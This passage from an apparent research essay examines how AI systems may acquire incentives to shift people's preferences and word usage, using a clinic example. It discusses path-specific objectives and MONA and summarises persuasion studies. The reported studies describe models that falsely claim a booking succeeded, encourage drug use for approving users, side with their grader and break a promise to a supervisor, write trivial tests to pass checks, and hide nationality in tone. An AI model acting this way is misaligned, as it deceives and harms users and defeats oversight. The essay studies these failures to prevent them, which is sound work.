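Removing the incentive slowed the drift in preferences in all three versions, with the forecast version doing marginally better than the other two. The recommenders were about as accurate as ordinary ones, loyalty changed at about the same rate, and training took less than 15% longer.

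But preferences still drifted, and some drift occurred even when the recommendations were random. This follows from the assumption that people come to like what they see. Preferences also change faster when a user keeps seeing the same topic, and accurate recommenders tend to repeat topics. For example, an alternative method that moved recommenders to a new environment at every step slowed both learning and drift at first, but eventually made the recommenders more accurate and caused more drift.

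Farquhar and colleagues built the drift into the simulation, so the experiment doesn't measure how much real preferences change, but it shows that an AI can shift a protected variable by doing its job well. They could not say how much of the drift was harmful, because they had no account of which preferences would be desirable.

The clinic has a similar problem with random behaviour. An AI that writes discharge letters has to use "well" in some way or avoid it, and either choice may influence the doctors who read the letters. An AI that picked its wording at random would influence them too, perhaps by making the word seem vague.

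### The reluctant poet

Preferences can also change because an AI has given people what they wanted. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it, although his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would come to hate the life.

An assistant that maximises reward by Derek's initial preferences will encourage him to become a poet. Once he is one, his preferences change and he is miserable, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it still uses his initial preferences. Under his new preferences, each further step as a poet has a reward of −10. Carroll and colleagues add that one can construct examples in which the result is arbitrarily bad by the person's later preferences.

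Forecasting Derek's preferences doesn't help. If the assistant did nothing, he would never find out what a poet's life is like and would keep his ambition. An objective based on how his preferences would naturally develop therefore leads to the same course as one based on his initial preferences.

Carroll and colleagues use the poet to show that an AI can have an incentive to influence preferences even if its objective ignores any change in them, contrary to what some designers have hoped. The result depends on their definition, by which the incentive exists if every optimal policy makes the person's preferences develop differently from how they would have developed if the AI had done nothing. This definition is close to Carey's impact incentive, with inaction as the baseline. The result is compatible with the proof that a path-specific objective removes the ICI, because the assistant doesn't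 need Derek to hate poetry in order to achieve its objective. His unhappiness is a by-product of the life it steers him toward.

Scoring an AI by people's initial preferences can also leave it with an incentive to change their preferences as a means to something else. Carroll and colleagues note that the outcomes a person initially values most may be reachable only if the person's outlook changes. In the clinic example, an AI scored by the old standard could still score higher if a change in actual usage gave more patients sick pay and helped them recover. The full path-specific objective removes this incentive because it also assumes default usage when working out who gets sick pay and recovers. It doesn't help with the poet, whose case involves no such incentive.

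A case like the reluctant poet can arise in a clinic. Suppose people call anyone with normal test results "well". A harsh regime of diet and drugs would give 80 patients normal results, compared with 60 for ordinary treatment. After a year on the regime, patients and doctors would agree that nobody who lives like this is well, and by their new standard the number of well patients would be 20. An AI that uses frozen usage scores the regime at 80 and chooses it. An AI that forecasts usage under ordinary treatment also chooses the regime, because its forecast assumes that nobody has tried the regime and learned what it is like.

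This change is based on experience, unlike the one caused by the club's posters, and the designer would probably want the AI to follow it. An AI that surveyed usage again before its next decision would drop the regime, but only after its patients had spent a year on it.

Making the AI short-sighted doesn't reliably prevent side effects either. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a recommender can show news or clickbait. Clickbait gets a better response at first but leaves users disillusioned with the recommendations, which lowers later rewards. A recommender that plans only one step ahead chooses clickbait and destroys users' trust, although it gains nothing from the loss of trust. One that plans further ahead avoids clickbait because it accounts for that loss. But planning further ahead can also make other kinds of influence worthwhile, so Carroll and colleagues conclude that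 no planning horizon is safe in general.

### How easily does AI change people's opinions?

How much these side effects matter depends on how stable usage is. Farquhar and colleagues point out that stability is a matter of degree and hard to prove, though a single example can show that something is unstable. They suggest that political beliefs may be relatively stable, because most people can think critically and are influenced from many directions. Recent experiments have tested how far chatbots can move such beliefs.

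*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another group used an unmodified chatbot, and a third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a two-answer question, these effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

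The covert condition more closely resembles a side effect, because the influence came in small doses during ordinary use. It was still deliberate, so accidental influence on the same opinions might be even weaker. But a clinic AI might use the word "well" in nearly every conversation, while an economic policy probably comes up only occasionally.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied open persuasion in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. On a 100-point scale, AI systems moved people's agreement with policy statements 4.6 points more than elite debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. When the researchers surveyed 2,782 of the participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable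 0.4.

The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from how much information they provided. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited their messages to about the length and speed of the debaters', the systems made about 12 and were only as persuasive as debaters who had received coaching. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

A good clinic AI would also give patients a lot of information. The designer may want detailed explanations so that patients take their medicine correctly, but as a side effect, the same detail could make patients more likely to adopt the AI's standard for "well". The experiment doesn't establish this, because the researchers told the AI systems to persuade.

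We can use these results to estimate roughly when a penalty on changes in usage would be worth having. Suppose we measure usage as the share of assessors who apply the loose standard. Suppose also that the branded programme still helps one more patient than treatment, but shifts usage only as much as the experiments shifted opinions. The AI would then choose treatment if the penalty's weight were greater than one divided by that shift.

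| Size of shift taken from | Shift in percentage points | Weight above which the AI treats |
|---|---|---|
| Branded programme as described | 80 | 1.25 |
| One open conversation (Kalla) | 21 | 4.8 |
| One conversation, measured immediately (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 12.9 | 7.8 |
| One conversation, measured 5 to 10 months later (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 1.9 | 53 |
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion (Kalla) | 1 | 100 |

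For a one-point shift, the penalty would change the AI's choice only if the designer valued the current standard as highly as the health of all 100 patients. A sensible designer would accept the programme. This could change if small shifts added up, since one point every eight weeks would move usage by about 65 points in ten years. The fading that Hackenburg and colleagues found is some evidence against such a build-up, but they measured the effects of individual conversations and note that the consequences may depend on how often people talk to AI.

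### From opinions to usage

None of these experiments measured how people use a word. An AI could persuade someone that hospitals should discharge patients earlier, and that person may still call the same patients "well". A doctor could also pick up a looser standard for "well" from an AI's letters without changing any opinion that a survey would ask about.

Usage may be less stable than political opinion. People know their political views and defend them, and opponents compete to change them. Few people have a considered view about whether someone with controlled asthma is "well", and nobody campaigns for a strict standard. An AI that used "well" loosely might therefore meet little resistance.

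Other people's usage could either reverse a shift or sustain it. A patient who adopts the loose standard after talking to an AI may drop it again when friends misunderstand. But if the AI talks to all of them, each will find the others using the loose standard too. The change could then last, even though the effect of any one conversation alone would have faded. The experiments tested persuasion on people individually, so they could not detect this.

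A change in usage may also be harder to correct than a false belief. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. The AI could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory, but later corrections reversed the increase. Instructing the AI to give only accurate information also made it much worse at promoting conspiracies.

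Neither remedy applies to the branded programme. Its posters call coping patients "well", which is true by the loose standard and false by the strict one, so a rule against inaccurate claims wouldn't clearly forbid them. Correcting them would mean telling people which standard to use, and a designer who defers to usage has no authority to do that. The remedies could still help when a change in usage rests on a factual mistake, for example if people started calling coping patients "well" because an AI had wrongly told them the patients' symptoms were harmless.

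In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the persuasive power AI shows in studies has not appeared in the real world. Kalla's small covert effect fits this view. But people mostly look for AI persuasion in settings like elections, where votes are counted. If doctors gradually changed which patients they call "well", the change could go unnoticed for years, especially if the official figures improved at the same time.

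If people start to write and say words that chatbots favour, AI is influencing their language, but it may not be changing the standards they apply. A doctor who picks up "thriving" from an AI's letters may use it for the same patients the doctor used to call "well". Counting words would detect that harmless change but miss the effect of the branded programme, which keeps the same word and changes which patients it covers.

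A direct test would ask doctors to classify invented patients before and after several months of working with an AI. Some doctors would get letters that use "well" strictly, others letters that use it loosely, and a third group letters that avoid the word. The difference between the groups would measure the side effect of wording alone. To find out whether colleagues reinforce the change or undo it, the researchers would have to assign whole hospitals to each version and test the doctors again some months after the letters stopped.

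## Do trained AI systems have the incentives that the diagram predicts?

The theorems about incentives describe agents that choose optimally, but training doesn't always produce such agents. Suppose the clinic AI tries treatment at one clinic and the publicity campaign at another, then always repeats whichever gave the higher count. It settles on the campaign if the campaign gives 70 and treatment gives 60, which happens with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. Otherwise it settles on treatment, even though the diagram is the same and the campaign has the higher expected count.

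Some evidence suggests that behaviour at least roughly follows the training objective. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) trained transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, using only rewards. Models rewarded for the final outcome behaved most like a planner that considers every future step, while models rewarded for single steps behaved most like a planner that looks only one step ahead.

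Carey also cites a theorem by Richens and Everitt, which implies that an agent must have learned the causal structure of its environment if it can achieve its goals across a wide enough range of changes to that environment. A very adaptable clinic AI would therefore know that campaigns lead people to use the concept more loosely. But Carey cautions that real systems are not that general, and that designers often can't tell what a system knows from its millions of weights.

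### One system, two diagrams

Q-learning is a training method in which a system learns to estimate the reward that follows each decision $d$ in each situation $s$,

$$q(s, d) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s, d],$$

and picks the decision with the highest estimate. This is the system for which Carey draws two diagrams. The diagram of the whole system allows an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on the future state, and the smaller diagram, of the part that picks the decision, does not.

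Both descriptions can fit the same machine because of how it is trained. Suppose the clinic AI starts with an estimate of 50 for the campaign, and after each campaign moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards the assessors' count. A count of 70 raises the estimate to 52, and after many campaigns it hovers around 67. From then on, the AI only has to compare 67 with 62, because the 67 already includes the effect of usage.

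A designer could therefore truthfully certify that the smaller diagram has no ICI on usage, even though the AI would still campaign. Carey notes that the incentive still doesn't appear when the estimator is added to the diagram as a second agent whose goal is accurate prediction. Checking for an impact incentive would flag usage in both diagrams, but it would also flag almost any other AI that talks to people.

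A useful certificate has to cover the numbers used to train the AI's estimates. If the designer trains the AI on counts under default usage, its estimate for the campaign settles at 43, and it chooses treatment using the same picking mechanism.

The designer can also retrain the AI in a simulator where campaigns don't affect usage. If the AI switches from campaigning to treating, its original choice depended on campaigns affecting usage. This conclusion holds wherever an analyst draws the agent's boundary. Ward and colleagues likewise infer trained systems' intentions from how the systems' behaviour adapts. Carey hopes that a more basic theory of causal mechanisms could identify which variables are really decisions, but says that existing attempts still depend on the analyst's modelling choices.

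### Training on users' approval

Nobody has trained a language model on a count like the clinic's, but several experiments have trained models on a user's approval. The user's judgment then lies on the path from the model's reply to its reward, as usage does in the clinic.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs up or down. The researchers then trained the model to make well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and repeated the process.

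Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket, got an error message that the user couldn't see, and learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In conversations resembling therapy, it learned to encourage drug use or violence if the user wanted encouragement. Even when only 2% of users rewarded such replies, the model learned to recognise those users from their background information and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

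These behaviours correspond to different arrows in the clinic's diagram. Lying about a booking changes what the user knows, like leaving symptoms out of a patient's records. Finding users who reward encouragement is like sending patients to assessors who already use "well" loosely. The closest match to changing how people use a word is a setting where the model advises people who are unsure whether to do something harmful. Those who did it had a pleasant experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the model learned to play down the risks. Williams and colleagues call this setting unrealistic. The study is therefore stronger evidence that models learn ways to win approval than that they learn to change people's standards.

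They also tried two remedies. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, had little effect. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings, and it stopped the model from lying about bookings. But the model then steered users away from booking, which was harder to detect. A path-specific score could rate a reply by what the user would think of it after seeing the error message, so it would not need to recognise each trick.

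### Siding with the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied OpenAI's o3 at four stages of a capabilities training run that included no safety training. The aim was to learn whether the model does what users and developers want or what it believes is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs during training. The grader usually rewards what developers want, so the model's ordinary behaviour can't show which of the two it is following.

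They made the two conflict by training copies of the model on invented documents. For example, one copy learned that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones, and another copy learned the reverse. If $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ is how often a copy uses style $f$ when it believes that the grader $G$ prefers $f$ and the other party $D$ prefers the alternative, the measure is

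$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

A positive difference means the model sides with the grader. Højmark and colleagues taught the model the beliefs through training because a model that reads them in a prompt may treat the prompt as a test. They also checked the method on models they had trained to please a particular party, and it identified that party in most cases.

Across 14 sets of coding tasks, o3 increasingly sided with the grader during training. Its choices between users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law changed much less. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool it needed for its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

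| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Models trained to cheat on coding tests also sided with the grader more than the original models did. The average difference on one coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their method many times to get reliable results, so finding no effect in a new model would be hard to interpret.

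The experiment shows a response to the grader's standard, not an attempt to change it. A designer who defers to usage wants the AI to respond to the community's standard instead. An AI like the late version of o3 might follow the assessors' loose use of "well" even if it knew that every patient and doctor in town used the word strictly.

### Rewarding each step by its prospects

Some training methods already remove incentives from the objective. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces an action according to all the rewards that follow it. MONA uses only the immediate reward $r^I$ and an approval reward $r^A$, which is an overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later:

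$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_\pi \big(r^I(s_i, \pi(s_i)) + r^A(s_i, \pi(s_i))\big).$$

This formula doesn't include later rewards, so the causal influence diagram has no path from the present action through later states to the objective. By the same criterion that applies to usage, a MONA agent has no ICI on later states or rewards. It still has an ICI on the present state, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval.

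One of their experiments resembles the clinic's problem because the model helps set the standard for its own work. A language model writes tests for a programming task, then writes code that has to pass them. A grader checks whether the tests are correct but not whether they cover the whole task. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, and its code passed them while failing better tests that it hadn't seen. With MONA, the model got lower rewards during training but wrote better code. Models under both methods tried trivial tests, but only ordinary training reinforced them.

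In another experiment, a model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decides on the loan from the rewritten text alone. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicts the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicts it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to describe the same finances more favourably for some nationalities than for others, and to use that tone to decide. With MONA, it did about as well as a model can without using nationality.

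They also tested MONA in a small grid world, where an agent can block a camera and collect a reward twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from their released data that a neural network trained normally did this in 91.5% of cases, while one trained with MONA never did.

### How MONA differs from a path-specific objective

Both methods cut paths in the diagram that describes training but leave the AI's real influence in place. A path-specific objective cuts only the paths through usage, so the clinic AI still gets credit for health improvements that take years to appear. MONA cuts every path through later states and relies on the overseer to foresee those improvements, but the designer doesn't have to identify usage as a variable or estimate what it would have been by default. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues point out that the recommender with a frozen preference model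 is a special case of MONA, with approval as its only reward.

How well MONA protects the way people use a concept depends on what the overseer forecasts. If the overseer uses "well" strictly and forecasts how many patients will be well by that standard, treatment scores 60 and the campaign scores 40. If the overseer forecasts the assessors' eventual count, treatment scores 62 and the campaign scores 67, so the AI campaigns. With path-specific scoring, the campaign scores 43 even if no one recognises it as manipulation.

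MONA works better against schemes that the overseer doesn't understand. If some odd wording in discharge letters would lead people to use "well" more loosely over several years, ordinary training could reinforce that wording through the later counts. Under MONA, an overseer who saw no point in the wording would give it no extra approval. But if a letter changed the overseer's own idea of "well" before the overseer rated the letter, MONA would reward that change.

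The forecast also can't be based on observing what happens. In the loan experiment, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model make the decision and used the result as approval. The model again conveyed nationality through tone, and the frozen copy responded to it. This approach is related to decoupled approval, which also takes feedback from something other than the agent's own next action.

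An AI that relies on an overseer won't learn good strategies whose value the overseer can't foresee. It may also learn too little if the overseer is imperfect. Heath replaced the exact approval in the grid world with approval from a trained model. In the best run, the AI showed no cheating but did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under exact approval. That run had only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so more training might close much of the gap.

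### Incentives that training doesn't find

Trained agents sometimes fail to act on an incentive that exists. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues built a series of auctions in which two agents could both gain by taking turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of coordinating, such as using their opening bids to signal how much they could pay, but eventually went back to bidding up to their limits. The researchers attribute this to the training setup. Williams and colleagues expected more manipulation in conversations of up to ten steps than in those of one or two, but didn't find it, probably because their training was unstable over longer conversations.

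A clinic AI that never campaigns may therefore still have an incentive to campaign that its training was too weak to exploit. A better training method could lead it to campaign even if the diagram stayed the same. This is a reason to remove the incentive even from a system that behaves well.

### Goals that outlast their incentive

Removing an incentive from the objective doesn't remove a goal that the AI has already learned. Suppose the clinic AI can treat patients and campaign at the same time, and learns to do both when trained on the assessors' counts. If the designer then switches to the path-specific score, which neither rewards nor penalizes the added campaign, the AI may go on campaigning because training doesn't discourage it. Even a small penalty for shifting usage would discourage the campaign, but it would have the drawbacks of such penalties.

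A model's earlier tendencies can strongly affect what it learns from training. In one run of the loan experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so the model earned extra reward for mentioning nationality openly. It still conveyed nationality covertly through its tone. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues think that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training, and so rarely tried it. They also warn that if developers give a model a "character", it might pursue schemes that the training doesn't reward.

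Training on a path-specific score from the start would avoid the old habit, but the AI could still learn either to ignore its effects on usage or to do whatever the scoring process rewards. In training, both lead it to treat patients and score 62. If the AI later came to believe that its managers had started using the assessors' actual counts, it would start to campaign only if it had learned to do whatever is rewarded. Højmark and colleagues suggest that more varied training may not solve this, because a model that correctly predicts its grader also scores well on the new examples.

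### The smallest useful experiment

No published experiment seems to train a language model on a path-specific objective to stop it from influencing people or to protect the meaning of a term. *Causally-Enhanced Reinforcement Policy Optimization* (2025) comes closest. Its method rewards a language model partly for the influence that earlier pieces of text have on later ones, and separates direct influence from influence through an intermediate piece. But these paths are inside the model and don't pass through anyone's judgment.

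Carey suggests that practical work is rare because a designer needs either a causal model of the manipulation or data on how people change without it. A small experiment could avoid this difficulty by using a second language model as the assessor. The model in training would write a letter of at most 100 words about each simulated patient. It could use those words to give instructions for taking medicine, which would make the patient more likely to recover, or to tell the assessor what "well" means. The assessor would read the letter and a list of the patient's symptoms and decide whether the patient is well.

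One group of models would train on these decisions. Another would train on the decisions that the same assessor makes about the same patients when it reads a neutral letter instead. Scoring the second group this way keeps the original letter's effect on health and removes its effect on the assessor. Researchers can calculate this score exactly because they can run the assessor twice with the same random numbers, which is impossible with a doctor. The simulator should write the list of symptoms, since a model that wrote it could hide signals in the tone, as in the loan experiment.

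The researchers would measure the shift in usage by having the assessor classify a fixed set of borderline cases after reading each letter. If the trained models have the incentives that the diagram predicts, the first group's letters should shift these classifications more than the second group's, and the second group's patients should be healthier. The researchers could then change the assessor's standard, tell the models about the change and see whether they adapt their medical advice. Success would show that the objective works with a simulated assessor, but not that it protects how people use the concept.

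Two additions would test for learned goals. The researchers could continue training models from the first group with the second score and allow them more words than the medical instructions need. Any remaining persuasion would be a habit that the second score had not removed. They could also use the method of Højmark and colleagues on models trained only on the second score. One copy would learn from invented documents that the score now depends on the assessor's actual decisions, and another copy would learn that it still depends on decisions after a neutral letter. If only the first copy started telling the assessor what "well" means, the original model had learned to seek a high score rather than to leave usage alone.
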